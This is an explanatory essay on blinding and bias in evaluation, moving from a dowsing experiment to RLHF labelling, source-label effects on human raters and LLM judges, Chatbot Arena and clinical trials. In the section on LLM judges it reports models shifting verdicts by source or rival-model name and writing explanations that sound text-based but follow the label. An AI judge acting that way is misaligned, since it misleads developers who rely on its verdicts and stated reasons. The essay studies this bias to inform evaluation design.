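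The best single performance was also picked from many. Betz put the chance of one dowser's best run of ten trials at 0.2% if he was guessing. But 843 trials make about 84 runs of ten, and the chance that at least one of them would be that good by luck is roughly 15%. Betz added that the man had repeated his success in three more runs, and that the probability for all forty trials was still below 5%. If the later runs had gone as well as the first, the combined probability should have been far below 0.2%. Among 43 people who were only guessing, about two would reach the 5% level on average.

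Tom Napier, a reader of Skeptical Inquirer, used the digits of pi to show that selecting the best performers can make chance results look like skill. He treated alternate pairs of digits as pipe positions and guesses, which gave him 500 "phantom dowsers" with ten trials each. The best of them typically missed by 179 centimetres, somewhat better than the level Enright had labelled "moderate skill". Another reader, Donald Weitzel, worried instead that pooling everyone's results could hide one gifted person among many failures. Retesting promising people on fresh trials deals with both concerns. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society, six of the Munich dowsers did well in one series but scored at chance when they came back for another.

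Enright also objected that the researchers had left out some 400 people who took part in pilot studies, quoting the project's final report, which says that it did not take them into account. He inferred that these people had done badly but admitted that he could not document this. Betz denied that anyone had chosen the 43 for their performance, saying that they came, did the trials and left. Several later accounts, including McGill's, nevertheless state as fact that the pilots eliminated the poor performers.

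This objection seems weaker than the others. Choosing dowsers on their pilot results and then testing them on new trials would not by itself bias the new trials, because dowsers who had guessed luckily in the pilot would still be guessing. The results would be biased if the researchers chose which trials to report after seeing the outcomes.

Enright's last argument was that even the six best dowsers would have come closer to the pipe by standing in the middle of the line every time. Betz called this contradictory, since Enright claimed both that the dowsers performed at chance and that a strategy with no information would beat them.

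There is no contradiction, because when the measure is distance, the score expected by chance depends on how someone guesses. If the pipe is equally likely to be anywhere along 10 metres, someone who always picks the middle misses by 2.5 metres on average, while someone who picks a random spot each time misses by 3.3 metres. Neither knows where the pipe is, but the first person never misses by more than 5 metres. For a proper baseline, researchers would keep the dowser's guesses and shuffle the pipe positions many times, to see how often the shuffled positions match the guesses as well as the real ones do.

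Still, a dowser with a weak but genuine sense can lose to the midpoint. If a dowser's guesses are spread as widely as the pipe positions, they beat the midpoint on squared distance only when their correlation with the positions exceeds 0.5. Enright's argument is therefore strong evidence that the Munich dowsers were of no practical use for finding pipes, but weaker evidence against the tiny effect that Betz claimed.

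Whether the dowsers could see the wagon was never really in dispute. Skeptoid, a podcast that sides with Enright, calls the protocol "reasonably solid" but faults the interpretation. Double-blind conditions keep information about the target from reaching the dowser, but they don't stop a researcher who holds all the results from choosing which dowsers to feature or what to count as a hit. Similarly, a company could hide every model's name from its labellers and then discard the batches it found disappointing.

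### Scoring without a right answer

Although Betz and Enright disagreed, they had the same list of pipe positions, and anyone could check a guess against it. Preference data often has no such list, so the pass-mark calculation doesn't work, because it requires counting right answers. A labeller who prefers the newer model in 25 of 50 pairs might be guessing, or might be judging carefully between two equally good models.

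The German sceptics came close to this situation with a second dowser, who said that energetic disturbances made indoor tests impossible. They agreed to test him on the lawn if he could find a spot with a single "water vein", which he did with surprising ease. They marked the vein with sticks, blindfolded him, walked him around until he was disoriented, and had him approach from different directions. Some of the routes did not cross the vein, and on those his rod was supposed to stay still. He got none of the 15 trials right.

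ECSO's test checked whether the dowser could find the same vein twice, so nobody had to dig for water. The test was only single-blind, because the supervisor who guided him could presumably see the sticks, but any hints would have helped him. He failed, which showed that he could not find his own vein again without seeing where it was. If he had succeeded, the test would have shown that his responses were consistent, but not that there was water under the lawn.

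## What researchers convey to labellers

Labellers mostly learn what counts as a good answer from the people who pay for the labels. To influence how labellers rate, those people write the instructions, choose the worked examples, answer questions and decide who stays on the project. They could also unintentionally convey other things, such as a hope that the newer model will win, and a labeller could act on that hope without noticing. There is very little evidence of this unintended influence, although there is plenty that the deliberate influence works.

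### How OpenAI briefed and screened labellers for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI researchers hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small to make communication easier. They revised the instructions during the project as they gave feedback and became clearer about what they wanted to measure.

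A change in the instructions could reverse a label. Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but they usually had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A careful labeller comparing a helpful answer that contained a false claim with a less helpful but accurate one might rightly choose the helpful answer for training and the accurate one in the evaluation.

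Before hiring anyone, the researchers compared candidates' labels with labels they had already made themselves. They checked whether candidates flagged the same text as sensitive and ranked answers in the same order, and looked for about 75% agreement, though they did not apply this strictly. They also scored candidates' answers to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge. They chose from anonymised data, which partly blinded them to who the candidates were. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with experts and agreement among labellers as standard criteria for screening labellers.

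Screening labellers for agreement with the researchers can shift the data without changing any labeller's judgments. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other half agree on 70%. If candidates must agree on at least 75 of 100 test comparisons, about 91% of the first group will pass, but only 16% of the second. People who share the researchers' taste then make up 85% of the team, compared with 50% of the candidates. This shift involves no cueing, and hiding the models' names would not prevent it.

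Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of labellers who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data. They too strongly preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3, which supports the main result but does not rule out a slight bias in the original labellers' preferences. The original labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and a slight bias would hardly reverse such a wide gap. But it could change the outcome of many of the closer comparisons used to train a reward model.

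In a more detailed test, the researchers divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The small gap suggests that the labels did not depend much on which members of the team produced them. But all five groups worked for the same researchers and used the same chat room, so the test could not detect a bias that everyone shared.

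InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, probably as a side effect of an instruction to labellers. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed several possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would very likely explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labellers may have rewarded hedging too readily, and the reward model learned this preference. This was not unconscious cueing, because the instruction was explicit, but the researchers did not intend the effect.

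They acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly with their own preferences and called for more study of how instructions and interfaces affect labels. The 2026 accounts by Lambert and by Nie and colleagues suggest that buyers can still influence labellers in similar ways, through weekly corrections and loose criteria such as how engaging a reply is.

### Copying the worked examples

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets used to test language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the test questions after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the crowdworkers' questions. On average, 73% of the examples and 61% of the questions followed the pattern. In five datasets, the pattern was more common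 in the questions than in the examples. In one of these, a reading test called Quoref, 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the questions asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words.

Researchers and crowdworkers might both find the same phrase natural, so this overlap does not prove copying. The team therefore ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions with and without examples in the instructions. When the task was to ask about the duration of events, "how long" appeared in 68% of questions with examples and 38% without. For the Quoref task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% with examples and 8% without. Because "how long" was common even without examples, some of the overlap in the real datasets was probably natural phrasing.

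A model trained on a narrow set of questions can perform poorly on others. In DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, many questions begin with phrases such as "How many yards". A model trained only on questions that followed this pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. The gap disappeared when the training data also included the other questions.

These crowdworkers wrote text, whereas RLHF labellers mostly choose between answers, so the finding applies most directly to demonstrations, the sample answers that OpenAI's labellers wrote for an earlier stage of training. Worked examples of comparisons could pass on the researchers' preferences in much the same way. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) mentions a 2019 project in which researchers described the task to labellers partly through about 100 comparisons of their own.

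### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to influence labellers. Participants compared short routes that a delivery vehicle took across a grid. They all learned the same scoring system, which took away a point for each move and gave one point for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. There were still two sensible ways to decide which of two unfinished routes was better. One is to add up the points so far, which the researchers call partial return. The other is to count the points the driver has given up compared with the best possible play, which they call regret.

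Suppose the goal is six moves away. Route A goes three moves in the wrong direction but picks up two coins, for a total of -1. Route B goes three moves towards the goal, for a total of -3. A perfect driver who took over at the end of each route would finish with 40 points after Route A and 44 after Route B, so Route A loses four points and Route B loses none. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that a labeller prefers Route A if they go by the points so far (partial return), and a 2% chance if they go by the points lost (regret). Two people who want the same thing can give opposite labels because they understand the question differently.

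In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, the researchers displayed either the partial return or the regret of each route. They did not tell participants to use the number, but participants' choices shifted towards those favoured by the displayed measure. In another experiment, with ten people per group, they taught participants to calculate one of the two measures, and choices again shifted towards those it favoured. When participants then switched to a different game, only the training in partial return still had an effect. The researchers suspect that regret was tiring to work out.

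Rewording the question had less effect. One group of nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", and another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording shifted choices slightly towards partial return. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" This wording should have shifted choices towards regret, but the shift was too small to be reliable.

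In one version of the game, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to encourage preferences based on how much a route had improved the expected final score. The only statistically significant shift was towards regret, which they had not been aiming for. With so few people and so many comparisons, this could be a fluke. If it is real, the researchers conveyed something they did not intend.

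These effects may be smaller for chatbots. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models deals with single responses, where the different measures largely agree. The measures can differ when a labeller judges part of a longer task, such as the first few steps of an agent's work.

### Beliefs about the system

A labeller who knows that a system is still learning might judge a risky action partly by whether the system could do it successfully. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested this with videos of a simulated self-driving car. Participants compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed a faster drive that left little room for error, and the other a slower, safer one. Beforehand, some participants watched the car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, some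 watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest watched no video.

Of the 259 people who took part, 146 passed the attention checks. The analysis used 46 people from each group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the crash viewer would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Neither group differed reliably from the people who had seen no video.

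The crash probably lowered people's opinion of the car. When participants wrote about which skills the car needed to learn, GPT-4 rated crash viewers' comments as more negative about its safety. But a crash can also make people nervous about driving in general. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have shown another group a crash involving an unrelated car.

Nobody told the participants to favour caution after seeing the crash, so this is closer to an expectancy effect than the experiments with grids and worked examples are. But it is unclear whether the participants realised the video had influenced them.

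People may also change their answers because they know they are training an AI. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that annotators often do this, and that they sometimes override their own judgment to teach the system a norm. For example, someone who enjoys a rude joke might mark it down because they don't think a chatbot should tell it. This choice is deliberate, and a developer may welcome it. Hiding which model wrote the joke would not prevent it, because the labeller would still know that the labels were for training an AI.

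### Suggestions already filled in

In some annotation work, an AI fills in a label and a person checks it. For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers attributed each figure to an AI on screen, but they had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

Some annotators had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to mark it as incorrect. The little extra work led the first group to reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the others. The difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

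The researchers also tried to change what annotators expected of the AI by making its first three figures either all right or all wrong. This made no difference to how annotators treated the next seven, which is evidence against a strong expectancy effect. But annotators had to spot the early errors before they could think less of the AI, so the manipulation may not have changed their expectations much, as happened with DeChant's dog handlers.

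Existing attitudes did seem to matter. In a survey a week earlier, 1,230 of the annotators had answered questions about AI and automation. The more favourable their views, the more errors they missed and the less accurate they were, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so another trait of the sceptics, such as a habit of checking things, might explain the difference.

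Beck and colleagues gave every annotator a suggestion, so the experiment can't show what annotators would have written without one. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. They might have got many of those harder cases wrong even without a suggestion. Similarly, if a developer had an LLM judge choose an answer first and then asked labellers to confirm it, a fair test of the judge's influence would need a group that chose without seeing its answer.

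### Telling people what the researchers expect

Participants in these experiments could see what was influencing them, such as a worked example, a number on the screen, a crash or the AI's suggestion. They might not have noticed its effect, but it did not come from a researcher's tone of voice or stray remark. None of the experiments isolated unconscious cueing. To do that, researchers could keep the written instructions the same and change only what the project's coordinators believed, for example by telling half of them that model A was newer and the other half that model B was. If the labellers' choices then differed between the two groups, the coordinators must have conveyed their belief somehow.

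There is also evidence that researchers' expectations do not easily sway people's answers. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Mummolo and Peterson told survey participants the researchers' hypothesis. With more than 12,000 participants, this did not change the effects that the surveys were measuring. If people don't change their answers when told the hypothesis outright, a faint hint seems unlikely to do more. Tabach also describes a framework that separates knowing the hypothesis from wanting to go along with it and having a way to do so.

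This is good evidence that labellers won't shift their answers towards any hypothesis they guess, and it comes from far more people than all the experiments above combined. But a survey is a poor model of a labelling contract that lasts for weeks. A labeller who keeps getting corrections can gradually learn what the buyer likes, much as Hans learned from the carrots he was given as rewards.

Knowing what someone else expects is also different from expecting it yourself. A labeller who hears that the company hopes model A will win can disregard this, but one who has seen model A do impressive work may sincerely read its next answer more generously. Mummolo and Peterson's result applies less to the second labeller. For RLHF, repeated feedback and sincere beliefs therefore seem to be bigger risks than a single leaked hypothesis.

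### Whether labellers should share the designers' judgment

Much of this influence is acceptable if labellers are supposed to judge as the designers would, which Coyne calls the extension view. On this view, labellers apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. On the evidence view, labellers report facts that don't depend on the designers, such as whether a drug dose is correct or whether a community would find a phrase offensive. On the authority view, labellers represent the public and have some right to settle the matter.

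The extension view fits most of what OpenAI did for InstructGPT. If labellers stand in for the researchers, it is reasonable to screen them for agreement, answer their questions and overrule their mistakes. Coyne contrasts this with Anthropic's work from the same year, which mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. He thinks this approach reflects the evidence view, but that Anthropic diluted the workers' own judgment by also running a Slack channel for discussing hard cases.

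Independence has a measurable value on the evidence view. Suppose five labellers each answer a factual question correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If they all follow a hint from one researcher who is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Any two of them will then always agree, compared with 58% of the time if they judge independently. Someone who checked only agreement would think the hint had improved the data. Beck and colleagues give a similar warning about annotators who have all seen the same AI suggestion.

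On the authority view, a company can't remove labellers for disagreeing with its researchers and still claim that the rest represent the public. Coyne worries that a company could steer its labellers and present the outcome as the labellers' decision, making itself look less responsible for any harm. He recommends a separate process for each type of question. For example, designers can reasonably set a chatbot's tone, but people who know the subject should handle factual accuracy, and a representative group should decide whether the chatbot takes a stance on a political controversy.

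Unconscious cueing can still be a fault on the extension view, because what designers want from an answer differs from what they hope a comparison will show. They may want accurate answers and also hope that their new model will beat the old one. A labeller who senses this hope and favours the new model is not extending the designers' judgment, since the designers would presumably want to know if the new model were worse. The designers would then be making von Osten's mistake of taking the effect of their own cues as proof that they were right. So the extension view can justify telling labellers what a good answer looks like, but not hinting at which answer should win.

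### Why labellers may need to know about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues think labellers should sometimes know more about the system they are training. They give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a labeller who wrongly assumes it does may train a clumsy car to drive off the edge.

They prove that, in a simplified setting where labels contain no noise and the trained agent follows all of them, the agent loses at most δ/(1 - γ) in total reward if the labeller's estimate of an action's long-term value is off by δ. Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. With γ at 0.9, an error of one point can reduce total reward by up to ten points. This is a worst case, and many errors would cause no loss because they would not change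 which action the labeller preferred.

The researchers then simulated agents that made some of their moves at random on a small grid with cliffs. Simulated labellers judged the routes, assuming either that the agent never moved at random or that it did so at some fixed rate. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Agent's random moves | Labeller assumes none | Labeller assumes the true rate |
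|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | -4.07 | -3.70 |
| 50% | -8.45 | -7.36 |

Accurate beliefs clearly helped the clumsiest agent and may have helped slightly at 30%, but at 10% they made things worse. Underestimating a perfect agent did the most harm. When labellers wrongly assumed that it made 10% of its moves at random, its reward fell from 7.92 to 3.49. The simulation supports giving labellers accurate information, though less consistently than the theory might suggest. It involved no human participants, and the experiment with driving videos did not test whether better-informed people trained a better car.

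Labellers can judge a single chatbot answer, such as a recipe, by its text, and have little need to know how capable the model is. Knowing this matters more when they rate an agent that will keep working after the step they see. For example, a labeller who sees a coding agent begin a risky change to a database has to guess whether it can finish the change safely.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labellers examples of what the current agent does, including its failures. They regard selective examples as manipulation, because these could steer labels towards a result that somebody wants. This advice is compatible with blinding, since a developer can show every labeller the same representative examples without revealing which version of the agent produced each output they compare.

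## What changes when raters do not know who wrote an answer

Researchers can measure the effect of a source label by showing people the same texts with and without it. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) reports the fullest experiment of this kind. It used a 1947 book by the French writer Raymond Queneau that tells one dull story about a bus ride in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these from the English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and one without the letter "e". They then had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles.

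Each of 556 people compared five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that matched the style better. One randomly chosen group saw the passages labeled only A and B, and nothing in their task mentioned AI. A second group saw true labels, with one passage credited to Queneau and his translator and the other to GPT-4. A third group saw the same labels swapped.

The blind group chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, the group with true labels 47.8%, and the group with swapped labels 61.5%. Moving the human label from Queneau's passage to GPT-4's raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 points, so at least about one choice in seven depended on the label. The difference is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance, even allowing for each person making five choices.

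The swapped labels rule out the explanation that the AI label improved people's judgment by making them look harder and find real faults in GPT-4's writing. Any real faults were still there when GPT-4's passage was labeled as Queneau's, yet people chose it more often than the blind group did. If Haverals and Martin had used only the blind and true-label groups, better judgment could have explained the fall from 55.3% to 47.8%.

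The two labelled groups together chose GPT-4's passage 54.7% of the time, almost the same as the blind group. If a developer can't hide a label, putting it on each option equally often may therefore give about the right overall result, although many individual choices will still be wrong.

### Plain labels and a famous name

Some of the 13.7 points may reflect Queneau's reputation, since the human label named a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin tried more neutral wording, such as "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", but only on AI models.

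In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare human texts with texts by ChatGPT, Claude or Llama. The labels said only "Human Generated" or "AI Generated". The workers made 16,200 judgments across three tasks, and their choices shifted more than twice as much as those of Haverals and Martin's participants.

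| Share choosing the AI text | No label | True labels | Swapped labels | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau's styles (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasive writing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

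The effect can evidently be large even without a famous name. Zhu and colleagues report a preference of "over 30%", which is a relative increase. For rephrasing, for example, the human text's share rose from 48.8% without labels to 64.8% with true labels, an increase of 16 percentage points, or about a third.

The workers may have relied on the labels because they were reading quickly. The researchers discarded only responses that took less than 20 seconds, which is too short to read two persuasive texts of about 240 words each. The median time was just over four minutes, but someone who skimmed for a minute would have passed. Paid labellers who work against the clock might rely on labels for the same reason.

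The blind condition was also less clean than Haverals and Martin's, because workers had to guess which text was human before they chose, which made them think about human and AI authorship. They guessed wrong about half the time for rephrasing and persuasion and 43% of the time for summaries, so most could not work out the source.

### When a label makes judgments worse

These experiments show that labels change people's choices, but not that the blind choices are better, because questions of style have no correct answer. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used questions that do. In the study, 505 people each used a five-point scale to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a known logical fallacy, such as defending a practice just because it is traditional. Each group saw a single source label on all its comments, except for one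 group that saw no labels.

Comments with sound reasoning got similar ratings in every group, averaging 3.84. Comments with fallacies averaged 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with an AI label, and 3.35 with a human label. The human label removed roughly two-thirds of the penalty for bad reasoning. Hiding the source let people spot more of the fallacies, so the blind ratings were better in this case.

A true label distorted the ratings as much as a false one. People had written all the comments with AI assistance, and the raters who were told this gave the fallacies 3.37. Accurate source information can therefore distort a judgment that should depend only on the text.

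Labels don't always favour the worse text. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 100 people rated medical answers that carried random labels. They found accurate AI answers more trustworthy under a "Doctor" label than under an "AI" label, but the label made no detectable difference to their trust in inaccurate ones. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the inaccurate answers.

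People seem to use a label partly as a substitute for reading. Haverals and Martin's blind group took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict, compared with about 90 for the groups with labels. Nahar and colleagues ran sessions of under half an hour and found that people who saw either of the labels that put a human first finished about three minutes sooner than the others, and were just as confident. Eye-tracking in *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that people rely heavily on the label when deciding how far to trust a text.

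It is less clear whether people know how the label affects their ratings. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, with 1,260 participants, that raised or lowered people's expectations of a suggestion before they rated it. Higher expectations led to better ratings for suggestions of equal quality, and the researchers concluded that people tended to adjust their ratings unconsciously. But raters can also mark down AI writing on purpose, for instance because they think stories should come from people. Label experiments usually don't separate these effects. Blinding works against both, because raters can't act on information they don't have.

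In a task that required avoiding the letter "e", there was no sign that a human label helped GPT-4's answer, contrary to what a simple expectation effect would predict. GPT-4's answer contained nine e's, while the human answer had none. Only 6 of 33 people chose GPT-4's answer when it was labeled as human, compared with 12 of 31 when it was labeled as GPT-4's. These numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance. Labels may influence people less when they can check on the page whether an answer follows a rule.

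### Rival chatbots under each other's names

A labeller is more likely to care whether an answer comes from the new model, the old one or a competitor than whether a human wrote it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows people the same chatbot answers under the names of rival companies. In the classroom study *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students compared Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on questions about digital circuits. They knew the models' names and chose which ones to compare. The researchers wanted to capture the effect of brand familiarity, but they had no blind group, so nobody can separate that effect from the quality of the answers.

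In the closest controlled study, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. They first read a web page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of the participants, the page accurately described the model they would use. Another third read about a better model from the same company's family, and the rest read about a worse one from that family. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message to a recruiter and invent funny acronyms.

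Before they started, people who expected the better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected the worse one rated it at 4.79. Both groups' views became more realistic as they worked, but Morabito and colleagues report that the gap did not fully close. The people with high expectations had, on average, used weaker models, which makes any remaining gap more striking.

The paper gives two different orders for the first survey and the web page. In its outline of the procedure, the survey comes first, which would mean the page could not have caused the difference in those first ratings. In the rest of the paper, the survey comes after the page. The second order is probably correct, because a difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0009).

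The description also changed the conversations. On the acronym task, people with high expectations sent more and shorter messages, and their final submissions were about twice as close to the model's wording. Everyone did this task last, so the effect may reflect either the open-ended task or the time already spent with the model. In live annotation, a belief about the model could alter the prompts and replies before anyone gives a rating, so hiding the model's name only on the rating screen would be too late to prevent this.

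However, the introduction did not detectably change GPT-5's quality scores for the finished work, whereas the model's true capability did. People also rated a whole session with one model, which is a looser judgment than choosing between two answers on the same screen. The study makes it plausible that a model's reputation affects preference labels, but it can't be used to estimate by how many points.

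### Labels shown to LLM judges

Language models used as judges can also respond to source labels, sometimes more strongly than people do. Haverals and Martin gave the Queneau pairs to 13 models. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time with no label, 29.8% with true labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, so swapping the labels raised its share by 34.3 points. All 13 models favoured the human label. The results were much the same with the neutral wording and with labels that credited one of the passages to "an award-winning AI".

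To check whether the label effect was specific to GPT-4's writing, they had 14 models write passages and judge one another's passages against Queneau's. Across 17,596 judgments, the effect was 25.8 points.

These judges' explanations for their choices also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary when the text was labelled as his, and criticised the same words as excessive when it was labelled as AI-written. Swapping the labels changed the judge's choice in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of judgments on identical texts. Reading the explanations would not reveal the problem, because each one sounds like a reason based on the text.

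Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned this bias partly through RLHF, from people who prefer human writing. That is possible, but the models could also have learned it from the many complaints about AI writing in the text they were trained on before RLHF. Testing the same model before and after RLHF would help separate the two explanations.

When Nahar and colleagues gave their comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the labels barely changed the models' ratings of the logic. These models were newer than Haverals and Martin's judges, and their task was different. They rated the reasoning in one comment at a time, whereas Haverals and Martin's judges had to choose between two passages on a matter of taste. A slight bias can change the answer in a forced choice between close alternatives, but it may not show on a five-point scale.

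Some LLM judges also react to the names of rival models, but nobody seems to have tested whether people do. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to write blog posts on ten titles and then pick the best post for each. Claude picked its own post 46.7% of the time without names, 60% with true names, and about 18% when its posts carried Gemini's name. Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time without names but only 11.3% with true ones. These shifts are large, but ten titles are too few to establish how any model treats a competitor in general.

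Names mattered much less in a test on medical questions. Showing them reduced eight judges' preference for their own model by only about 8%, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that most of the preference was present when names were hidden. Deleting names from an LLM judge's prompt takes almost no effort, so developers have little reason to leave them in, even if the benefit varies.

### How often labellers see a source

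In ordinary RLHF labelling, both answers usually come from AI. A bias towards human authors can affect the choice only when a person wrote one of the answers. Model names can't bias raters towards either answer when both come from the same model, and Meta's annotators apparently don't see names at all. Much preference labelling may therefore already be blind to the source in the simplest sense, but developers publish too little about their labelling screens to say how much.

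This limits what a developer can gain by hiding names. Suppose one comparison in 20 reveals which model wrote which answer, and a favourable name raises a model's share by 7 points in those comparisons, about half of Haverals and Martin's effect. The favoured model's overall share would rise by only about a third of a point. The rise would be larger if names were visible throughout one part of the project, such as a contest between the new model and the old one. Its effect on training would also depend on whether the reward model can link it to something in the text.

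Model names are harder to hide from ordinary users who give feedback. If users give all of a new model's answers more thumbs-up ratings because they are excited about it, this does little harm as long as training compares those answers only with one another. But if a developer pools ratings from the old and new models, training will reward the new model's habits because of its reputation.

Public leaderboards deal with this by hiding model names until people vote. At Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes before seeing their names. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports about 4,700 valid anonymous votes after the first week, when LMSYS already excluded votes cast with names showing. The site, now called Arena, keeps the same rule. Software picks the models and no coordinator briefs the voters,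 so this is closer to a double-blind test than most paid labelling is.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors can also choose two named models and compare them side by side. Arena collects these votes for research but leaves them out of the rankings. Many of the same models are also compared anonymously, but the difference between the two sets of votes may not isolate the effect of names, because people who choose a particular pair probably differ from other visitors in what they ask and what they already think of the models. Arena could measure the effect much more clearly by revealing the names in a small random share of its anonymous contests and leaving those votes out of the rankings too.

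Even when voting is blind, companies can influence which results the public sees. They use Arena to test unreleased models under codenames, often several versions of one model. Arena adds a model's score to the public leaderboard only if the model meets both the company's release criteria and Arena's requirements. A company that tests ten versions and releases the one with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score was partly luck, much as the best of 43 dowsers would look skilled even if all were guessing.

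### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer than AI researchers have. In a clinical trial, an assessor may have to judge whether a patient's movement has improved or a wound has healed well, often with no correct answer to check against. If the assessor knows who received the new treatment, their hope that it works could affect their judgment.

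Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, compared blinded and unblinded assessors' judgments of the same yes-or-no outcomes in 21 trials with 4,391 patients. They measured treatment effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower number makes the treatment look better. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were on average 0.64 times those of the blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerated the treatment effect by 36%.

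A few biased verdicts are enough to produce a difference like this. Imagine a trial with 100 patients in each group, in which blinded assessors record 14 bad outcomes with the treatment and 20 without it. The odds ratio is (14/86)/(20/80), or 0.65. If unblinded assessors upgrade three treated patients and downgrade three untreated ones, the counts become 11 and 23, and the odds ratio falls to 0.41, which is 0.64 times the original. Only 3% of the patients have changed category. In the real trials, the median share of patients whose misclassification accounted for the exaggeration was also 3%.

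Blind and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of cases in the 12 trials with data on agreement. Most of their disagreements must have cancelled out, leaving a small net difference in favour of the treatment. A developer who finds that blind and unblinded labellers usually agree should therefore check which model their disagreements favour.

Comparisons of other outcomes gave similar results. In 2013, the same group covered outcomes measured on a scale. Unblinded assessors found an effect 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did, according to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*. For the time until an event, unblinded assessors' hazard ratios were 0.73 times as large as those of blinded assessors. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the exaggeration at between 27% and 68%, depending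 on the type of outcome.

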